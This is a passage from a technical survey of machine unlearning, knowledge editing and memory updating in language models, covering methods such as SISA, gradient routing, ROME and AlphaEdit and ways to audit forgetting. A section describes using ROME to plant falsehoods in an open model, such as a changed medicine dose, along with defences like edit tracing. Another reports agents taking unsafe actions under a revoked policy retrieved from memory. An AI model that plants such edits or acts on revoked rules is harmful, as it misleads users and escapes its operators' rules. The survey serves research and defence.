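With ten shards, ten deletion requests affect about 65% of the shards and thirty requests affect about 96%. Consistent with this, Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops helping once there are about three times as many requests as shards. *Efficient Knowledge Deletion from Trained Models through Layer-wise Partial Machine Unlearning* (2024) also lists simultaneous requests on several shards as a limitation.

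Accuracy also falls, because each model learns from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled eight deletions from a set of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining and lost less than two percentage points of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, it was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 deletions, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from models already trained on other images reduced the drop in accuracy to about two points, but SISA cannot then delete anything from that earlier training data.

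Language models fit this design badly. They need enormous amounts of text, and each of ten models would see only a tenth of it. They also don't produce labels to vote on. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) had to replace SISA's majority vote for tasks such as generating data. Ten language models could average their predictions for each token, but the company would have to run all ten every time. The most serious problem for dangerous knowledge is repetition. A customer record sits in one shard, but a laboratory technique may appear in thousands of documents across all ten shards, so deleting it would require retraining every model.

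### Confining the knowledge to removable weights

Gradient routing keeps a single model but controls which of its weights learn from which text. In ordinary training, every example produces a gradient, a set of numbers that determines how much each weight should change. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, block part of this signal. If $a$ is the output of a layer and $m$ is a mask of ones and zeros chosen for the example, the layer passes on

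$$x = m\,a + (1-m)\,\text{stop}(a),$$

where $\text{stop}(a)$ has the same value as $a$ but lets no gradient through. The prediction is therefore unchanged, but only the unmasked part of the layer learns from the error. The developer sends all gradients from dangerous text to a reserved group of weights and deletes that group after training.

A developer who can label the dangerous text could filter it out instead, so reserving weights for it is worthwhile only if that handles labelling mistakes better. Cloud and colleagues argue that it does, through an effect they call absorption. Once the reserved weights have learned a subject from labelled documents, they also become active on unlabelled documents about it and predict much of that text correctly, which leaves less error for the other weights to learn from.

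Researchers tested gradient routing by training a small model on children's stories and trying to remove its knowledge of stories that mention forests or trees. When they labelled only some of these stories, gradient routing removed more of that knowledge than filtering the labelled stories out of the training data did. It also made the model worse at the other stories, in proportion to how much text they routed.

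A larger model, with 0.7 billion weights, gave a mixed result. The researchers routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome". Deleting the reserved weights at first hurt the model on both kinds of text, raising its loss by 1.69 on hazardous biology text and by 1.94 on general text. After a short repair on general text and retraining on two biology documents, the biology loss was still 0.18 above its original level, while the general loss was only 0.03 above. The removal was therefore selective, but retraining on two documents is a very weak attempt to recover the deleted knowledge.

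Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version that does less damage. It lets the signal pass through the whole network and blocks only the final changes to the weights. The training data fall into three groups:

- **Labelled dangerous.** The whole model processes the text, but only the reserved weights change.
- **Labelled safe.** The reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them.
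- **Unlabelled.** Training proceeds normally and can change any weight.

Dangerous documents that the classifier misses end up in the unlabelled group. To measure how much the rest of the model learns from them, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on the English stories and 965,000 Spanish tokens. The leakage was therefore

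$$\frac{965{,}000}{144{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.7\%.$$

With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because every missed document trains the model in the usual way. Leakage also fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but that range is far too small to predict leakage in a commercial model.

A more realistic test tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on English Wikipedia, using Wikipedia's own imperfect topic labels. For comparison, a weak filter removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and the environment. The routed model ended up worse at biology than either filtered model and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did, but it needed about 5% to 6% more computing to reach the same general performance. Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on biology until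 it matched a model trained on everything in that subject.

| Method | Fine-tuning steps needed | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Routing to reserved weights | 350 | 92 million |

Some of the routed model's resistance to relearning came from its slightly poorer general performance. In the later stages, it relearned at about the same rate as a weakly filtered model of equal general quality. These models were too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the evidence covers only how well they predict biology text, not whether they could help someone misuse biology. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could still supply the missing knowledge in context.

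One training run of this kind produces both a complete model and a reduced one, as Li and colleagues' proposal for two levels of access requires. But both versions of the method require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to finished models that use a mixture of experts. Each layer of these models contains many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The method, REX, adds eight experts to every layer and trains the router to send hazardous text to them. Only the new experts learn from that text, while the original experts train on general text without the new ones. The developer then removes the new experts and applies RMU lightly to clean up what remains.

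Removing experts from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with REX lowered its WMDP biology score from 83.2% to 32.4%, and putting them back raised it to 80.8%. The removal also lowered the model's MMLU score from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly because of losses in biology and health. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, the REX model scored 42.8% on WMDP biology, compared with 78.3% for a model unlearned with RMU alone.

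That comparison shows that a developer can keep training its own model before release, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the public version resists attack. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the complete model with the removable experts in place and took them out afterwards, so the experts could absorb any hazardous knowledge that came back. Someone who downloads the reduced model and fine-tunes it has no such experts to remove, and wouldn't want to remove them anyway.

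In another model, Intern-S2, much of the biology knowledge seems never to have moved into the new experts. Removing them lowered the model's biology score only from 79.4% to 64.3%. The RMU cleanup lowered it to 29.6%, but the same fine-tuning raised it back to 55.0%.

### Training a fresh model on safe outputs

Developers often use distillation, which means training a new model, the student, to reproduce the next-token probabilities of an existing model, the teacher. They usually do this to make a smaller, cheaper model. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) found in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that distillation can also keep unwanted knowledge from passing to the student.

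The researchers trained two student models until they matched, almost perfectly, the outputs of a teacher that had learned English but no Korean. One student had previously learned Korean, and the other started from random weights. When the researchers fine-tuned both on Korean, the first student relearned it quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the teacher did.

A developer can make a model unlearn dangerous knowledge, then distill that model, the teacher, into a new student model. The teacher may still hold the knowledge in its weights, but the student trains only on the teacher's outputs. The developer doesn't have to label the whole training set, because unlearning needs only a small set of examples of what to forget and distillation can use unlabelled text.

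Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. To save computing, Lee and colleagues damage the unlearned model instead of discarding it:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to wipe out. The damaged model then learns from the undamaged one until it has regained at least 95% of its performance on the knowledge to keep, or has gone through the training data once. A higher $\alpha$ makes relearning slower, but the repair takes more computing. The method, called UNDO, at its strongest resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing that such retraining needs, and labels for only 0.01% of the data. That figure leaves out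 the computing used to train the original model, so filtering well from the start takes less overall. But if a developer already plans to distil a model, unlearning it first adds little computing.

Those figures come from experiments on Korean and arithmetic with small models. On WMDP, UNDO slowed relearning in Gemma-2-2B, but the MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they distilled too little, since they used text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. The student also depends on a good teacher. In the arithmetic experiments, RMU left the teacher with some ability to multiply and divide and damaged its addition and subtraction. Its student resisted relearning less well than students of better teachers.

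### Keeping facts in a database

A limited memory language model learns to look facts up instead of memorising them. *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025) introduced the design, originally under the name "large memory". The design stores each fact as an entity, a relation and a value, for example Napoleon, birth date, 15 August 1769. GPT-4o marked such facts in 1,000 documents, and smaller models trained on these examples marked the rest of a Wikipedia collection. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts and a training text with a lookup inserted before each value.

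Training then skips the values. If $V$ is the set of positions in the text that hold a looked-up value, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t \notin V} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

so the model gets no reward for predicting "1769". It does learn to write the query for Napoleon's birth date and to continue the sentence once the database has supplied the answer. A search program compares the query with the stored facts by meaning, so the wording need not match exactly.

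The lookups made small models more accurate. In biographies written by a model with 382 million weights, they raised the share of correct facts from 14.0% to 31.9%, close to Llama-2-7B's 34.0%. They also made forgetting simple. On the TOFU benchmark, Zhao and colleagues deleted the database rows about the chosen authors, and the model passed the statistical test for forgetting without retraining or losing other knowledge.

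The design needs extra computing for annotation and for the lookup text, and it didn't keep every fact out of the weights. On a test of completing short factual statements, the 382-million-weight model scored 58.1% with its database and 38.5% without it. Some of the answers are easy to guess, such as the profession of someone the sentence describes as "an Indian", but probably not all of them are.

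### Auditing 12,228 deletions

A single score before and after deletion cannot show why an answer survives. Raeesi and Roed (July 2026) traced the surviving answers to their source in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*. They used facts from Zhao and colleagues' database and built twelve small databases of their own, with four versions each for countries, politicians and sports. The Base version held only the facts themselves. Alias stored them under alternative names, Noise added rows that led to the same answer by another route, and Collision added similar rows with different answers. They deleted 2,038 facts and asked about each in six ways, for a total of 12,228 tests.

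Take the capital of the United States in the Noise database about countries. Raeesi and Roed put each question to the model under three conditions:

1. **FULL.** The database is intact. A successful lookup finds the row "United States, Capital, Washington, D.C." and the model gives that answer.
2. **DEL-ON.** They delete this row, along with any that states the same fact under other names, but leave lookups on. The search now finds "Government of United States, Seat of Government, Washington, D.C.", and the model still answers "Washington, D.C."
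3. **DEL-OFF.** The row stays deleted and lookups are off. If the model still names Washington, the answer must come from its weights. If it doesn't, the database supplied the answer in DEL-ON.

For a fact $f$ with the correct answer $o$, let $Y(f, c)$ be the model's answer under condition $c$. The audit scores two things as 1 or 0:

$$\text{left in the weights: } L(f) = \mathbf{1}[Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) = o]$$

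$$\text{recovered by retrieval: } R(f) = \mathbf{1}[Y(f, \text{DEL-ON}) = o \text{ and } Y(f, \text{DEL-OFF}) \neq o]$$

A third measure, the retrieval artifact rate, counts correct answers in DEL-ON when no row the search returned states the deleted fact. It nearly always equalled $R$. Raeesi and Roed prove that the two must be equal whenever the deletion is complete and the weights don't supply the answer, so the match confirms that they had deleted every alias but does not identify another cause. Retrieval can also cause false answers. In the Collision database, the search for the deleted capital found the row for the largest city, and the model answered "New York City". The audit gives no overall rate for these errors.

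| Database | Correct with all rows in place | Still correct after deletion, from weights or retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' | about 46% | 0.7% |
| Base | about 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | about 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | about 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | about 33% | 13.6% |

Only about 14 of the 12,228 answers (0.11%) came from the weights. Nearly all the other answers that survived deletion came from neighbouring rows. The form of the question made a large difference before deletion but little afterwards.

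The averages make deletion look more successful than it was. In three of the twelve custom databases, the model got at most about 1% of answers right even with every row in place, so there was almost no knowledge to delete. Excluding one of these, the Noise database about politicians, raises the Noise average from 13.6% to about 21%. In the Noise database about countries, the model recovered between 23% and 46% of the deleted facts, depending on how the researchers asked. However, they had set the search program to return the closest row even when nothing passed its usual similarity threshold. A system that returned "unknown" in such cases might have recovered fewer.

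The 0.11% figure is also weaker evidence about the weights than it seems, because an answer counted as a leak only if it matched the correct one exactly. When the model completed sentences about countries with lookups off, its output contained 13% to 18% of the words of the correct answers in three of the four databases, although almost none of these answers counted as leaks. Some of this overlap may be chance. More importantly, the model had learned to rely on lookups, which returned "unknown" when they were off. This is a fair test of what an ordinary user would see, but an attacker could fine-tune the model to answer without lookups, which the audit did not try. The audit also covered only one model, with 382 million weights, and 100 facts from the released database. A deleted fact could have many more neighbours among all 54.6 million rows.

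Raeesi and Roed propose storing alternative names as pointers to a single record and extending each deletion to rows with a similar meaning. Extending deletions would remove the "Seat of Government" row, but if the operator sets the range too wide, it could also remove the true fact that New York is the largest city.

A home address fits this design well because it is one value attached to one person. Instructions for growing a virus don't divide neatly into entities, relations and values, and Zhao and colleagues' method leaves such text in the ordinary training data. A developer would still have to filter that text out or confine it to removable weights.

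## How are outdated facts replaced?

In July 2024 Keir Starmer replaced Rishi Sunak as prime minister of the United Kingdom. A language model trained on text from 2023 still names Sunak when asked who the prime minister is. If developers only erased that answer, the model might invent a name. A correction has to replace Sunak with Starmer and update facts that depend on the change, such as which party governs. It also has to leave other facts unchanged, including that Sunak was prime minister in 2023. Developers can try to do this by changing the model's weights, which is called knowledge editing, or by updating an external memory that the model reads.

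### ROME: one fact, one matrix

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced rank-one model editing (ROME), which many later methods build on. ROME represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (United Kingdom, prime minister, Rishi Sunak), and replaces the object with a new one.

The first step is to locate the layer where the model recalls such facts. Meng and colleagues do this by running the model three times:

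1. **Clean run.** The model reads "The prime minister of the United Kingdom is", and they save all its activations.
2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the input for "United Kingdom", so the model usually loses the answer.
3. **Restored run.** They keep the noise but put back one saved activation, then measure how much of the right answer's probability returns.

In GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by an average of 18.6 percentage points over 1,000 facts. Restoring a single activation in layer 15, at the subject's last token ("Kingdom"), brought back 8.7 points. Most of the effect at that token came from the MLP layers in the middle of the network. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reports differences between where tracing locates a fact and where editing works, so these results support editing those layers less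 strongly than they seem to.

The second step treats the chosen MLP layer as a store of keys and values. The layer's first matrix helps turn the incoming activations into a vector $k$, the key. Its second matrix, $W$, turns the key into another vector, $v = Wk$, the value. On this view the key identifies the subject and the value carries what the model recalls about it. The edit needs one new pair:

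- $k_*$ is the key for "United Kingdom", averaged over short random passages that end with those words.
- $v_*$ is the value that should come out. A search finds a vector that makes the model answer "Keir Starmer" when it replaces the layer's normal output. The search penalises vectors that change how the model completes "United Kingdom is a".

The third step changes the matrix:

$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

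Here $W'$ is the edited matrix, and $C = KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are the keys of existing knowledge. Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from Wikipedia text, so it measures how strongly the keys from ordinary text lie along each direction. $\Lambda$ is the wanted value minus the current one, scaled so that $W'k_* = v_*$ exactly. Of all the matrices that satisfy this condition, $W'$ changes the values of the existing keys least, measured by total squared error.

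Real keys have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Let

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad C = \begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad k_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad v_* = \begin{pmatrix}1\\6\end{pmatrix}.$$

The current value is $Wk_* = (1,1)$, which stands for Sunak, while $(1,6)$ stands for Starmer. Then $C^{-1}k_* = (\tfrac14, 1)$, its product with $k_*$ is $\tfrac54$, and $\Lambda = (0,5)/\tfrac54 = (0,4)$. The edited matrix is

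$$W' = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac14 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&5\end{pmatrix},$$

and $W'k_* = (1,6)$, as intended. Suppose the key for France is $(1,0)$. Its value was $(1,0)$ and is now $(1,1)$, so the edit has disturbed France by 1 unit. Leaving out $C$ would have disturbed it by 2.5. The formula protects France because $C$ marks the first direction as heavily used.

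Meng and colleagues tested ROME on CounterFact, a benchmark of deliberately false facts to insert. After the edits, GPT-2 XL gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% when the prompt was rephrased. Its score on similar subjects whose answers should not have changed fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. But ROME edits one fact at a time and in one direction. After the edit above, the model needs a second edit to give Starmer's office in response to a prompt that starts with his name.

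### MEMIT and AlphaEdit

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts many facts together and spreads the change over several layers. If the columns of $K_*$ are the new keys and those of $V_*$ the wanted values, each layer's update, in the compact form given in *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024), is

$$\Delta = (V_* - WK_*)\,K_*^\top\,(C + K_*K_*^\top)^{-1}.$$

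MEMIT balances the new facts against the existing ones that $C$ represents, whereas ROME forces each new fact to fit exactly. This balancing let MEMIT handle about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) adds a restriction on where the change can go. It takes a sample of keys to preserve, $K_0$, and computes a matrix $P$ that keeps only the directions those keys do not use, so that $PK_0 = 0$. Applying $\Delta P$ in place of $\Delta$ gives

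$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

which means that the preserved keys return the same values as before. In the small example, suppose all the keys to preserve lay along the first axis. The edited matrix would then be $\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&6\end{pmatrix}$. The United Kingdom's value is still $(1,6)$, and France's stays at $(1,0)$.

This protection covers only the sampled keys. In *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, Suresh and Hariharan (2026) made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B with the original code. The edits succeeded in 99% of cases, as the original paper reported, but the score on neighbouring facts fell from 89% to 69%.

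### Whether the consequences follow

A new prime minister changes other answers too. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects and test for them in six ways. Applied to the running example, their tests would look like this:

- **Logical generalisation.** Asked what office Starmer holds, the model says prime minister.
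- **Compositionality I.** Asked who is married to the prime minister, it names Victoria Starmer.
- **Compositionality II.** Asked who leads the government of the country where the BBC is based, it names Starmer.
- **Subject aliasing.** It gives the same answer for "Britain".
- **Preservation.** Where a question has several right answers, adding one keeps the others. Adding Starmer to the Labour Party's leaders should not remove Tony Blair.
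- **Relation specificity.** The capital is still London.

Although Cohen and colleagues counted only edits that had worked and questions the model could answer beforehand, ROME, MEMIT and a third method, MEND, averaged only 38% to 66%. Edits to well-known subjects, which have more consequences, were especially hard. On GPT-J, ROME passed 53.8% of the logical tests for randomly chosen facts and 5.5% for popular ones. On LLaMA, writing the new fact into the prompt with the words "Imagine that" scored 29 points higher than ROME.

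Newer work has not closed the gap between recalling a new fact and answering questions about its consequences. In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit to insert a full benchmark of facts into Llama 3.1 8B, one after another. The edited model gave the new answer 69.5% of the time but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions about consequences. For a DeepSeek reasoning model, the figures were 46.0% and 7.6%, and it already answered 4.4% of the consequence questions correctly before editing. A simple system that looked up the new facts in a text store scored 90.0% and 45.3%.

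In reasoning models, an edit can also fail partway through an answer. Ren and colleagues found cases in which an edited model produced the right next token but then reasoned its way back to the outdated fact, sometimes with invented explanations. In the running example, the model might first answer Starmer and then conclude that the answer is Sunak.

### Realistic tests and long sequences of edits

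Early papers reported success rates near 100%, partly because of how they scored answers. In teacher forcing, the test supplies each correct token before the model predicts the next, so a model given "Keir" only has to add "Starmer". The test also cuts the answer off at the expected length, so nobody sees whether the model would have gone on to repeat itself or contradict the answer.

In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) let edited models write freely and had another language model judge the whole answer. With this test, average success for six methods on Llama-2-7B fell from about 96% to 38.5%. After 1,000 consecutive edits to each of three models, average success was about 9%, and ROME and MEMIT scored 0.2% or less. Plain fine-tuning on the new facts did best, at 40.5%, but severely damaged unrelated knowledge.

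How many edits a model can take depends on the method and the model. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit was stable up to 3,000 edits, but after about 5,000 the model lost general ability and refused unsafe requests less often. In Anand (2026), *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence from bad*, Qwen2.5-7B scored at chance on MMLU after 1,000 edits with the same method. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports better results than competing methods after 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, so the limit can probably be raised. But it used the usual editing scores, which can miss serious damage. In Anand's experiments, three of five combinations of model and method fell to chance on MMLU while measured edit success stayed at 100%.

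Anand also found damage that MMLU did not detect. After 1,000 edits with a cautious form of fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B's MMLU score was unchanged, but the model was worse at judging when to rely on a document that contradicted its memory, even on subjects the edits had not covered. In a test where every search returned a correct, an outdated and a misleading document, its accuracy fell from 59.2% to 47.1%. The test was deliberately harsh, but it suggests that developers who edit a model and also connect it to a search tool could make it worse at using the search results.

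### Updating an external memory

In an external memory, the software records the change of prime minister by adding an entry naming Starmer, valid from 5 July 2024, and putting the same date on Sunak's entry as its end, so the record of 2023 stays correct. Looking up entries slows each answer, according to Ren and colleagues, but adding a fact is much quicker than editing weights.

The software also needs a rule for which entry replaces which. In *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026), an entry can be replaced only by an active one in the same slot, such as "UK prime minister", and then carries a pointer to its replacement. *MEMOIR* (2026), which has no fixed slots, looks for a newer entry that is close in meaning to an older one and appears to contradict it, then asks a language model three differently worded questions. If more than 60% of the verdicts favour replacement, it retires the older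 entry without deleting it. This part of *MEMOIR* has not yet been tested at full scale.

Slots can also delete facts that are still true. *Ground Truth First* (Spencer, 2026) tested several memory systems on invented users. A program generated each user's life as a list of dated facts, turned the facts into chats and emails, and then questioned the systems about them. One system stored a permanent allergy in the slot for current health, so its replacement rule, working as designed, overwrote the allergy when the user caught a cold.

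The best systems in Spencer's test correctly answered 120 and 121 of 123 questions about updated facts. They retired the old entry and mentioned its value in the new one, as in "Starmer, who replaced Sunak in 2024". This method also answered 79 of 81 questions about past values correctly, compared with 72 for keeping separate dated versions, which put outdated values back in the model's context. Scores were much lower in two other studies Spencer cites. On a benchmark of fact updates, Mem0 and Zep, another memory system, scored 18 and 7 out of 100. In the other study, an agent that kept its own limited notes fell from 68% to 28% on updated facts as conversations grew 24 times longer.

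OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now run background processes that rewrite stored memories about users to keep them current, according to *Supersede* (2026). None has released a benchmark or a description of its method, so outsiders cannot tell how often these processes leave outdated facts in place.

### Why systems keep using the old entry

A search by meaning won't reliably rank an entry naming Starmer as UK prime minister above an older one naming Sunak, because both match the question "Who is the UK prime minister?" equally well. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, including countries' heads of government. On the 468 facts held back for testing, ordinary similarity search ranked an outdated version first 53% of the time.

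The obvious fix, moving the newest match to the top, made the search look much better but left the older entry in the results. The table shows how two language models, Qwen2.5-14B and GLM-4.6, answered when given the top five results.

| Method | Current version ranked first | Correct answers without dates (Qwen / GLM) | Correct answers with dates (Qwen / GLM) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything, rank by similarity | 46% | 56% / 61% | 96% / 96% |
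| Keep everything, put the newer of the top two first | 93% | 33% / 68% | 96% / 94% |
| Overwrite the old version | 97% | 98% / 97% | 98% / 97% |

Without dates, the repair lowered Qwen's score by 23 points, but reversing the order of the results turned that loss into a 14-point gain. Showing the year beside each entry solved most of the problem with almost no overhead. This requires trustworthy dates, and Mem0, for example, does not return the dates during which a memory is valid.

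Overwriting works only if the software can detect that two entries concern the same fact. The overwriting method in the table matches full names. When later entries used short forms, as people do in conversation, it ranked the current version first for 17% of questions, down from 97%. Giving it a list of short forms and matching names in the question as well as the entries raised this to 91%.

Some systems record that a fact has changed but don't use that record when searching. In a test on 150 of the facts, Graphiti, the engine behind Zep, usually marked the old version as invalid, but its default search didn't use the marks. It returned the current version first for 35% of questions. When Murshed made the search use the marks, the figure rose to 83%.

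It can be dangerous for a memory system to retrieve a rule that it has marked as outdated. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, gave agents memories that contained a revoked policy and its replacement. In one scenario, the revoked policy let a single reviewer approve a software release, which the new one forbade. Graphiti with its default settings and Mem0 with its normal filter switched off always returned both policies, with the revoked one ranked first. Across nine models, agents took the unsafe action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Telling them to disregard outdated facts lowered this only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. Filtering out revoked entries before the agent saw them lowered it to zero.

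The 43.1% is not an estimate of how often this happens in practice, because the researchers made sure that both policies were in the memory. A filter works only if the system has marked the old entry. When Shen and colleagues supplied the change as ordinary text, Graphiti recorded the revocation in four of nine scenarios and Zep in six. Mem0 and two other systems recorded none and kept both policies. The researchers built a guard that checks for contradictions itself, but an early version used the order of the search results to guess which entry was older. On one system, this version hid the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the rate of unsafe actions from zero to 100%.

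A system can delete an outdated entry outright, but a mistaken deletion is permanent. Murshed ran two language models with a method that lets the model edit or delete related entries, and the smaller one left no version of 13% of the facts in memory. *TEPA* (2026) instead moves a contradicted entry to an archive that auditors can read but ordinary searches cannot reach. This seems the best compromise for outdated facts that nobody has asked to have erased.

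*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a memory can be stale even when its provenance link is correct. For example, a note that names Sunak as prime minister may link to a genuine government page from 2023, so an auditor also has to check whether anything newer has replaced that page.

### Editing as a way to plant falsehoods

ROME's formula is the same whether the new fact is true or false, and researchers usually test it with false ones. Meng and colleagues warned that people could use it to add misinformation or bias to a model. Someone could download an open model, change the safe dose of a medicine, and publish the result under a familiar name. A single edit barely affects general test scores, so users would have little reason to suspect it. *CounterMoral* (2026) applied ROME to moral judgements rather than facts.

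Editing adds little to an attacker's options, since anyone who can change the weights can also fine-tune the model on false statements. However, a precise edit takes less effort than fine-tuning and is harder to notice.

A stronger reply is that edits leave traces. ROME adds multiples of a single row to a matrix, as in the small example, where the change is $\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&4\end{pmatrix}$. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses this pattern to identify the edited layer, and uses the edited matrix to identify the relation, such as "prime minister". A MEMIT update that combines many facts generally lacks this pattern, so the method may miss it. Users can protect themselves more reliably by comparing a downloaded file's checksum with the original developer's. This reveals any change to the weights, though not what the change does, and it doesn't help if the developer made the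 edit.

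## How can anyone prove that a model has forgotten something?

Suppose a company trains a model on text that includes a customer's emails. She asks the company to remove them, and it later tells her that the model has forgotten them. She can't check this herself, and before a regulator can check it for her, the regulator has to decide what would count as proof.

### Comparison with a model that never saw the data

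Under exact unlearning, the strictest standard, a method run repeatedly must produce the same probability distribution of weights as training from scratch without the forget set (here, her emails). *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) requires this for every training set and every forget set. The definition therefore applies to a method, and nobody can confirm that a method meets it by examining one model.

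Approximate unlearning allows a small distance between the two distributions. A common version comes from differential privacy, a mathematical standard for limiting what a result reveals about any one person's data. If $\theta_u$ is the weights after unlearning and $\theta_r$ the weights after retraining, then for every set $S$ of possible models

$$\Pr[\theta_u \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_r \in S] + \delta, \qquad \Pr[\theta_r \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[\theta_u \in S] + \delta.$$

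Let $S$ be the models that correctly complete the customer's phone number, and suppose 2% of retrained models would do so, by luck or because the number is also on a public page. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the share of unlearned models that do so must be between about 1.7% and 2.3%. A method therefore also fails if its models complete her number too rarely.

The comparison model is the obstacle, because training it means repeating the original run, and one run is not enough to estimate a distribution. Thousands of people may each ask for different data to be deleted, although Bogen and colleagues note that a company could handle requests in batches. A company that had already trained the comparison model would also have little reason to keep the unlearned one. Designs such as SISA reduce the retraining needed, but only if the company adopted them before training.

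Researchers can compare the unlearned model with a retrained one on small problems such as TOFU. TOFU's statistical test compares how strongly the two models favour true answers over false ones, and a method passes if the difference isn't significant. Passing is weak evidence when the test has few questions, because such a test misses many real differences. For larger models, Yoon, Jun and No suggest comparing against a substitute, such as a copy of the model saved before it saw the disputed data. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes replacing the retrained model with a condition on the outputs that an auditor can check statistically.

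### Asking the model

Most studies skip the comparison and just question the model, but a failure to answer shows only that the prompts they tried didn't draw out the information. A common score is ROUGE, which measures how many words an answer shares with the true one. Researchers treat a lower score as better forgetting, but a model that never saw the data still makes sensible guesses, which share some words with the true answer. A model that refuses every question scores zero, so by this measure it has forgotten more than a model that never saw the data.

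A correct answer does not prove that deletion failed, either. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because people had published their own holiday photographs from Disney World under these licences.

Asking a model about the deleted text also doesn't show whether it has kept skills it learned from that text. Yoon, Jun and No imagine a developer who trains a model on another company's worked mathematics solutions without permission, then has to make the model unlearn them. The model might refuse every problem in that collection and still be much better at mathematics than if it had never seen the solutions. They also cite experiments in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples, planted to make a model misbehave. Existing unlearning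 methods often failed to remove the misbehaviour.

### Membership inference

Membership inference means guessing whether a particular item was in a model's training data. A simple version relies on the fact that models tend to give higher probability to text they trained on. The auditor computes a familiarity score $s$ for each text in the forget set and for similar texts that the model never saw, then calculates

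$$\text{AUC} = \Pr\big[s(x_{\text{forget}}) > s(x_{\text{control}})\big],$$

the chance that a random forgotten text looks more familiar than a random control. A score of 1 means the auditor can always tell them apart, and 0.5 is no better than a coin toss.

The result depends heavily on the controls. In *Unlearning at Scale*, Abdullah X (2025) trained a toy language model on 2,009 short texts and then removed the influence of 45 of them. The resulting model scored 0.423, too far from 0.5 to pass the study's own audit. But a model retrained from scratch without those 45 texts scored 0.411, so it would have failed too. Presumably the 45 texts differed from the controls in some other way. Comparing the unlearned model's score with a retrained model's, as the benchmark MUSE does, is safer, but it again requires retraining.

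An AUC near 0.5 shows that this score can't separate the two groups on average. A few emails could still stand out, or a better attack might succeed. The test also checks for documents rather than facts. The customer's email may score as unfamiliar even though the model can still output her address, having learned it from another source.

### Probing the activations

An auditor with access to a model's weights can look for traces of memorised text that never appear in its output. One tool for this is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations. In *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, Rupa and Andy (2026) used probes to test whether a model's activations still mark a passage as memorised after the model has stopped reciting it.

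Their starting point was Pythia-70M, a small open model that recites the opening of the MIT software licence almost word for word. They wrote a paraphrase in the same style, which the model had not memorised. A probe can easily separate one such pair by recognising the words, so they trained it on several pairs and tested it on a pair it had never seen. To allow for ordinary differences in wording, they also measured how well a probe could separate two paraphrases, neither of them memorised. The signal at layer $d$ is the difference in accuracy:

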